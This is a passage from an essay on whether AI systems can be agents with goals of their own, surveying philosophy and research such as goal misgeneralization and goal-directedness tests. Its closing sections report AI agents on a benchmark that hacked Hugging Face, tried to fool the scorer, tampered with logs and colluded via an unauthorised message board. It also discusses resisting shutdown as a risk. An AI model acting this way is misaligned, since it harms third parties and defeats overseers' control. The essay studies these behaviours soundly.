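This difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter for agency. A mechanical clock has no software to separate from its gears, and it isn't an agent. If biologists learned to record the complete state of a bacterium and build an identical one from the record, they could separate its information from its matter, yet the bacterium would go on feeding and repairing itself as before.

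Engineers could also stop separating software from hardware. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described "mortal computation", in which a network learns to exploit the quirks of one piece of hardware, so that its knowledge dies with that hardware. This wouldn't satisfy Jaeger, since a factory would still make the hardware. He doesn't think a robot body helps either, because someone else provides its sensors and motors, whereas a bacterium makes its own receptors and flagella. He accepts that programs can imitate self-production and that some can change their own rules as they run, but they still don't build the computers they run on. All these objections rest on self-production, so the separation of software from hardware adds little to his argument.

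### An engine block and a coconut

Roli and colleagues have a different argument, about what algorithms can discover. An engine block is part of what drives a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight. Its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and someone could crack coconuts on its corners. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
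2. One use doesn't follow logically from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell you that it will open a coconut.
3. An algorithm can find only those uses that are in its initial description of the world or that follow from it.
4. So algorithms cannot find genuinely new uses, and organisms can.

Roli and colleagues allow that a planning program could find the coconut trick if its data included the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break when hit against such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. They wouldn't call that a discovery, because the programmer would already have supplied everything needed. They compare the program's world to a set of Lego bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways that the manufacturer has fixed. A person with a cutter and some sticky tape can reshape the bricks and join them in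 ways that nobody could have listed.

The argument depends on what it means for a use to follow from the initial description. The fact that nobody can list all the uses does not establish the conclusion, because nobody can list every English sentence either, yet a finite set of rules can generate endlessly many of them.

In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated characters to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The characters got no reward for using these objects, only for hiding or for finding the hiders. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get in. When the hiders began locking the ramps in place, the seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box across the floor to the shelter. The researchers had not known that their simulation allowed this.

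Box-riding was already implicit in the simulation's physics, as Roli and colleagues would say, but cracking coconuts on engine blocks is implicit in real physics in the same way, and so is everything a crow can do with a stick. If "following from the initial description" includes following from the laws of physics, the limit applies to crows as well. If it means somebody must have written the use down beforehand, the hide-and-seek characters went beyond the limit.

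A robot can meet objects that its programmers did not describe. Roli and colleagues reply that a robot bumping into an engine block at random can't know that the block's hardness is useful and that moving it to the left isn't. They argue that it could complete all the steps needed to open a coconut only by luck, because it can't tell whether it is getting closer. But robots needn't rely on random bumps alone. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes robots that learn how the world behaves from raw sensor data and use this to predict the effects of their own actions. In *Self-organized control for musculoskeletal robots* (2016), a robot arm with a pendulum attached found a way of moving that swung the pendulum in circles. This is only a small step towards opening a coconut, because the swinging didn't solve a problem.

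Organisms also rely on luck. In Lenski's experiment, *E. coli* began to use the citrate around it only after a chance mutation. Roli and colleagues think that even bacteria can find new uses for things, though probably in a much more limited sense. If a lucky mutation counts as finding a new use, a robot's lucky bump should too.

### Deciding what matters

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Denis Walsh and others ask how a system picks out what is relevant. Relevance depends on the creature as well as its surroundings. For a single-celled paramecium, water is like a thick syrup that it has to drill through. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined shape instead.

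AI researchers know a version of this difficulty as the frame problem. In 1984 Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, but the bomb goes off just after it starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still listing things to ignore when its bomb explodes.

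Solving a problem by computation requires specifying the goal and the options to search through. Deciding which options to include is another problem that would need its own search, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't help, because a system has to recognise the important features of a situation before it can choose the right rule. Relevant things also don't share a property that a program could look for. Since organisms do pick out what is relevant, Jaeger, Walsh and their colleagues conclude in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that organisms can't do so purely by computation. They accept that a program can imitate the process, but think no program will ever capture all of it.

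The regress has to stop somewhere in organisms too. *E. coli* doesn't work out whether aspartate is relevant; it has receptors for aspartate because cells with such receptors left more descendants. This inherited answer can also mislead it, which is why it swims towards methyl-aspartate. If selection can end the regress by building in an answer, training should be able to do the same for a network. The regress therefore doesn't prove that a program can't judge relevance as flexibly as a person can, though it may still be unable to.

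A defender of *Naturalizing relevance realization* can reply that aspartate matters to the bacterium, whereas nothing matters to a network. But the regress argument concerns only the ability to pick out what is relevant to a task, which is different from caring how the task turns out. Researchers are already trying to give programs more of this ability. *Realize What Matters* (2026) uses the same theory of relevance, citing Jaeger's work on it, to derive computational principles for organising large contexts.

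One can also doubt that anything matters to a bacterium. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) argue in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* that simple organisms follow rules just as programs do, so if the meaning of a program's behaviour exists only in an observer's head, the same is true of a bacterium's. In their view, things have meaning for a system only if it sees itself as having goals. They wrote a program that starts with no notion of a goal and observes its own actions, such as moving a block. It learns what each action requires and what it changes, works out what goal its actions could be described as pursuing, and then explains them as steps towards that goal. They don't claim that the program feels anything.

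The comparison with bacteria is a fair challenge to Jaeger, because his own example of a simple organism dealing with relevance is a bacterium that evolved to tell food from poison. But he can answer it without appealing to an observer, because a bacterium that finds no food eventually disintegrates, while a program described in its own output as trying to build a tower of blocks is no worse off if the tower never gets built.

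### What capability tests can show

Jaeger also claims that algorithms can't compete with people at handling ill-defined problems and ambiguous information, or at using common sense. Yet planning a cheap wedding is an ill-defined problem, and a language model asked to do it often gives a usable answer. Jaeger would say that the model is really doing something well-defined, completing text. But a system can follow precise rules while dealing with ill-defined problems. A bacterium's chemistry also follows rules that biologists can write as equations, and Jaeger doesn't conclude that a bacterium lives in a small world.

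*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on problems much like the coconut. In each of about 14,000 tasks, the usual tool was missing and another object had to do its job. A sealed box, for example, can be opened with the hard, sharp tip of a key. The models often chose a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60 per cent when they also had to identify the right part and the property that made it work. Increasing model size soon stopped improving the results, and instructions to reason step by step helped little. The tests included the GPT-5 family, but developers have since released stronger models, so the scores may be out of date.

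These failures give Roli and colleagues less support than they might seem to. Qian and colleagues built the tasks from a list of more than 150,000 uses for the parts of some 4,000 objects. A test whose answers come from a list can't show whether a model could find a use that isn't on any list. They also compiled the list with the help of a language model, which suggests that such models can at least propose a great many uses.

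Written tests of the frame problem have a different weakness. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) presents the problem to language models as a prompt. Whoever writes such a prompt has already chosen which facts to mention, and choosing the relevant facts was most of the difficulty for Dennett's robots.

Roli and colleagues use a riddle to illustrate how people switch from one way of seeing a problem to another. It looks like an arithmetic puzzle, but the solution is to count the closed loops in the shapes of the digits, so 8809 gives 6. Similar riddles are common online, so a language model that solved this one might only be repeating a memorized solution, and a fair test would need new riddles.

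Someone who agrees with Jaeger can call any success mimicry. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares an AI system to a recording played in a courtroom, which may contain the same words as a witness's testimony, but only the witness is bound by the norms of testifying. The comparison is weak because a language model, like a witness, can answer questions that nobody has asked before, and a recording can't. *Agency and Architectural Limits* also claims that the imitation breaks down in novel contexts, under adversarial pressure and when objectives conflict. Researchers can test this claim, and it would become less convincing if breakdowns grew rare. But if every success counts as mimicry, no test could count against the view, and failures shouldn't count in its favour either.

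Tests like these therefore bear on Jaeger's premise about ill-defined problems and on whether algorithms can find new uses for things. But even a high score can't show that a model makes itself or that its goals serve it.

### Agency without life

Some philosophers don't think an agent has to be alive. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, training brings a network's outputs closer to correct answers, such as the labels people have given to photographs. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But a network that labels photographs only learns to give a better answer to each one, while a reinforcement learner can also exploit how its outputs affect its later inputs.

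Suppose a program in a maze can turn left for 1 point, which ends the game, or turn right for nothing now and 10 points at the next step. Reinforcement learners commonly value a choice by adding up the rewards that follow it:

value = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the immediate reward, *r*₂ is the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, turning left is worth 1 and turning right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The program learns to turn right because of the later reward, although nobody has labelled that turn correct.

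On this view, a language model trained only to predict the next word in existing texts is not an agent. Developers now often train such a model further by reinforcement, which might make the same network an agent, at least if its rewards depend on the outcome of a series of its actions. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada likewise treats reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems.

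Jaeger would object that a programmer chose the rewards. Butlin can accept this, because his criterion is whether a system has learned to act for the sake of later effects, which need not benefit the system. The program in the maze can therefore be an agent in his sense even though it gains nothing from its 10 points. The two could agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

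*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways, and allows for both natural and artificial agents. A chess program that looks ahead has this ability, but a swimming *E. coli* apparently doesn't, since it only compares the present chemical concentration with that of a few seconds ago. The definition therefore includes some programs but excludes an organism that Jaeger considers a true agent.

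Luciano Floridi's account of agency requires neither life nor intelligence. In 2004, he and Jeff Sanders proposed that an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, applies his account to ChatGPT and similar systems. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's summary of a lecture by Floridi, such systems solve problems and have serious consequences without any understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, objects that ChatGPT is not a free-standing system. Wong (2025) complains that Floridi and others assume that artificial systems can act, without asking whether or how this is possible.

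Lawyers may not need to answer that question. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which concerns legal liability, calls AI systems goal-oriented because they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes, without claiming that they want anything. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that companies have legal agency without being conscious. It also answers the charge that AI systems only simulate thinking by suggesting that what matters may be how a system is organised rather than whether it is biological.

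That reply doesn't fully answer Jaeger, who also says that living things differ from non-living ones in their organisation, not in what they are made of. The disagreement is about which kind of organisation an agent needs. Simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated calculator really adds. If acting is like digestion, a process by which a body keeps itself going, a program that imitates it isn't acting. But if acting is more like playing chess, where one chooses moves for what they lead to, a program can really do it.

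López-Díaz and Gershenson agree with computational accounts that agency requires an internal organisation that selects among possibilities, but think these accounts wrongly neglect how organisms keep replacing their own material. They distinguish systems confined to rules that someone else has fixed from systems that can physically rebuild their own constraints. Jaeger similarly says that, to be an agent, an algorithm would have to produce its own hardware, to its own specifications and for its own goals. A program that ran the mines, factories and power stations needed to replace its own chips would come much closer to this than any current system, even if every decision it made were a computation.

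## Testing artificial systems for goals

No current program can build its own chips, yet many programs behave as though they had goals. When people ask whether such a program really has one, they may be asking any of three questions:

- Does it behave as if it were pursuing the goal? One can test this from outside, by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the program still heads for the same outcome.
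- Does something inside it represent the goal and cause the behaviour? To find out, researchers have to measure the program's internal states, then alter them and see whether the behaviour changes.
- Is the goal its own? The relevant facts are where the goal came from, whom it serves and whether the system maintains itself.

Different tests for goals can give different answers about the same system. A homing torpedo behaves as if it were pursuing a ship, but the goal belongs to the navy. A signal inside the torpedo registers the direction of the sound and steers it, though whether that signal represents the ship is debatable.

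### Running past the coin

The game-playing networks that learned to run right instead of fetching a coin are an early example of a learned goal differing from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from ordinary incompetence, in which a program loses its skills in the new levels and gets stuck or runs into an enemy. These networks kept their skills but used them to reach the wrong place.

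During training, the coin always lay beside a tall wall at the end of the level, so the program might have been heading for the wall rather than just running right. To test this, the team made the wall permeable. The program reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The network has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. But the actor ran past the wall, so anyone who had inferred the program's goal from the critic alone would have wrongly predicted that it would stop there.

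The programs learned the wrong goal because of a coincidence in the training levels, and removing the coincidence mostly prevented this. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that programs trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a program that learned to fetch the coin in the new levels without any information about rewards there.

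### If actions had different effects

An agent, according to Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, is roughly a system that would change how it behaves if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

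0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time. Choosing left now gives 0.7. A mouse that finds this out over repeated trials and switches to the left passes the test.

The test excludes things that merely happen to produce a good result. A rock that exactly fits a pipe stops water well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

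A thermostat fails too. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and leave it on as the room gets colder. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built the thermostat to switch the heater on when the room is hot. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it.

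*E. coli* gives a similar result. Suppose aspartate always came with a slow poison that the cell couldn't detect. Swimming up the gradient would now harm the cell, but the cell would still make longer runs whenever aspartate increased. Its methylation loop would keep adjusting to the level of aspartate, not to how swimming affected the cell. But over many generations, mutants that ignored aspartate would probably leave more descendants. Something like this happened in the laboratory populations mentioned earlier, once warming no longer reliably signalled that oxygen was about to run short.

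So the test places what adjusts behaviour to its consequences outside both systems. For the thermostat it is an engineer, and for the bacterium it is natural selection. An engineer can foresee that the room will be cold and want to prevent it, but natural selection has no foresight or desires, so the source of the adjustment need not have a purpose. Someone who thinks a bacterium is an agent because it maintains itself can therefore accept the test's result and deny that it settles whether the bacterium is an agent.

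The trained network in the coin game does not count as an agent under this test. Developers usually freeze a network once training ends, so if someone then swapped the left and right buttons, it would keep pressing the old one. If the buttons had been swapped before training, the training process would have produced a different network, and Kenton and colleagues count that process as the agent.

Language models are harder to classify. Their weights are usually frozen too, but a prompt can state that two commands have swapped effects. If the model then switches to the other command, it has passed the test without retraining, at least for that change. In this respect it is more like the rats that stopped pressing a lever for pellets that had made them ill than like a bacterium.

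The test can also reveal aims that nobody intended. A program that recommends videos or articles might learn to push people towards extreme opinions, because it can then predict their clicks more easily. Some researchers had proposed preventing this by rewarding the program for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model usually comes from data on how earlier users reacted to recommendations. If people had reacted differently, both the model and the recommendations would differ. The program's behaviour is therefore still adjusted to how it changes people's opinions.

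### Choosing a frame

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on which variables a researcher includes in the description of a system. For Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, this is true of any measurement of agency. They start from the definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which they divide into four conditions, and argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each one:

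- **A boundary.** When a person feels their way with a stick, one can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Being the source of its actions.** Whether a system qualifies can depend on which causes the description includes.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always gives the same setting could have the goal of giving that setting. A reward of zero for everything is also consistent with any behaviour at all.
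- **Adapting to circumstances.** *E. coli* adapts if any change in its tumbling counts. It doesn't if only a change in the rule that governs its tumbling counts.

Biologists who disagree about whether a virus is an agent often use different definitions. If Abel and colleagues are right, two people could agree on a definition and still disagree about whether something meets it. This happens with the thermostat, because whether it supplies its own energy depends on whether the heater counts as part of it.

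But Abel and colleagues also say that the choice of frame is arbitrary, which seems too strong. Speed is relative to a frame of reference too, yet the police have a good reason to measure a car's speed relative to the road. They have also changed the condition about boundaries. In the original definition, the system draws its own boundary, as a bacterium does by making its membrane. If an observer can draw the boundary anywhere, the result unsurprisingly depends on the observer.

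Their argument works better for software. A company can run a thousand copies of one network, each with its own instructions, memory and tools. One could call each copy, the network or the whole group the agent, and software has no membrane to show which of these is right.

### How hard does a language model try?

A program may fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

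GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. In this invented example, random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, the model's abilities would allow 18, and it builds 17. It scores 2/3 because it gains 2 of the possible 3 centimetres over the random average. A clumsy model that does its best can score 1, which is higher than the score of a skilful model that takes shortcuts.

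The team gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, and each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The team also asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, and used the errors to simulate how well that model could have chosen its two blocks. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Each model did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

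Most models performed below their capabilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Encouragement in the instructions helped Gemini 2.0 Flash only a little.

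These scores measure only behaviour directed at a goal the user has stated. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early might therefore be pursuing brevity very effectively. The team ran these tests in March and April 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested whether more recent agents keep working until they have completed a stated number of items, and reports that even strong agents still have difficulty when the number is high.

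*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a different approach, close to Dennett's intentional stance. It scores a system by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is trying to maximise some quantity. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that a mouse searching for cheese where there is none would score zero, because no path is better than another and searching looks the same as wandering. Scheffler raised the same difficulty for the cyberneticists with his example of a cat at an empty mouse hole.

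Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how one could tell whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. But researchers can often design a situation in which two particular goals lead to different behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall, even though nobody can list every goal that would fit. For example, offering a hungry mouse bread would help show whether it wants only cheese.

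### A map inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a language model's internal representations as well as its behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, some open and some full of walls. The model received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. It chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time in the smallest grids and 79 per cent in the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

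When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues' programs had also made detours for useless keys, after training in mazes where keys were scarce.

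To see what the model represented, the team trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict what is in each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It rarely missed the goal square, but it often labelled the neighbouring squares as the goal too.

The team then checked the model's mistakes against these maps. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the recovered map. This suggests that the model was often moving towards the goal using an inaccurate map. Some of the agreement may be chance, because two of the four possible moves are often right in an open grid. In the most maze-like grids, where chance agreement is less likely, the figure was only 37 per cent.

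A probe can recover information that the model never uses, so the team also altered the internal activity. Altering a single layer at the positions they had tested did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the team altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Altering every layer at the text of the grid is much like showing the model another grid. Arghal and colleagues therefore say it is still an open question whether these representations cause the behaviour.

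*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) has better evidence that an internal state causes behavior. It studies models that write programs in several steps, such as the steps of a sorting algorithm. Certain components of a model encode the next step, and this encoding can make the model write the same step in a different programming language. Since the resulting text is different, the encoding must represent something more general than the words to be written. This closely resembles an internal goal, though it is short-lived and serves a task set by the user.

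### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat that worked throughout the benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately but communicated through an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's August report, says 700 of them joined the attack.

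The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI had said the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR inferred that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. The difference matters in practice because moving the solutions somewhere safer would stop agents that wanted them, but not agents trying to fool the scorer.

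METR based its inference on records of what the agents did and wrote. The agents' actions fit the inference fairly well, since they kept working on the scorer after they had a cheat. Their writing is weaker evidence. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Even a genuine transcript may not reveal what caused an action, just as people may be wrong about their own motives. An experiment that altered the agents' internal states would provide stronger evidence, if anyone knew which states to alter.

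It is also unclear which agents had this motive. About 500 agents didn't join the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report on the LessWrong forum, quotes one that noticed another agent uploading malicious data and refused to take part. A motive that explains what the group did may therefore be wrong for many of its members. Inferring a motive also doesn't explain how training produced it, which METR has said should be investigated after serious incidents.

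### Does it matter whose goal it is?

Fooling a scoring program doesn't repair an agent or keep it running, so on Nicholson's account the goal of the attack was not the agents' own. Jaeger would say that no algorithm could have had a goal of its own. Both may be right, but neither view would have helped Hugging Face predict the attack. That would have required knowing what the agents tended to pursue, what they could do and how far they would go.

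Researchers can study all of this without deciding whom the goal serves. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. This finding gave some reason to expect trouble from agents on a hard cybersecurity test. METR also wrote that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

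A bacterium's activity serves its survival, so we can expect it to act in ways that keep it alive. A program that gains nothing from continuing to exist may still have a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't fetch a coin or fool a scorer once it has stopped running. Staying switched on can be a means to almost any goal, whether or not the goal is the program's own, and Kenton and colleagues mention self-preservation as a risk for this reason. Whether a program would try to stay on depends on whether it can foresee being switched off and do something about it, and one can test both.

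Knowing where a goal came from is more useful for prediction than knowing whether the program benefits from it. In the coin game, anyone who knows that the coin was always at the right-hand end in training can guess in which levels the program will go wrong. If a harmful goal comes from the user's instructions, rewriting them may be enough, but a goal that comes from training may persist. Researchers can investigate a goal's origin by varying the training, as Langosco and colleagues did, without knowing whether the program benefits.

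What happens inside a system also matters more than who the goal belongs to. In the original training levels, a program whose goal was to get the coin would have behaved identically to one whose goal was to run right, so watching them there could not have told them apart. Arghal and colleagues add that a system might behave well during a test because doing so helps it achieve some other goal. Evidence from inside the system could expose such cases before they do harm, but it is easy to misread. Someone who examined the critic would have correctly concluded that the coin didn't matter, but wrongly predicted that the program would stop at the wall.
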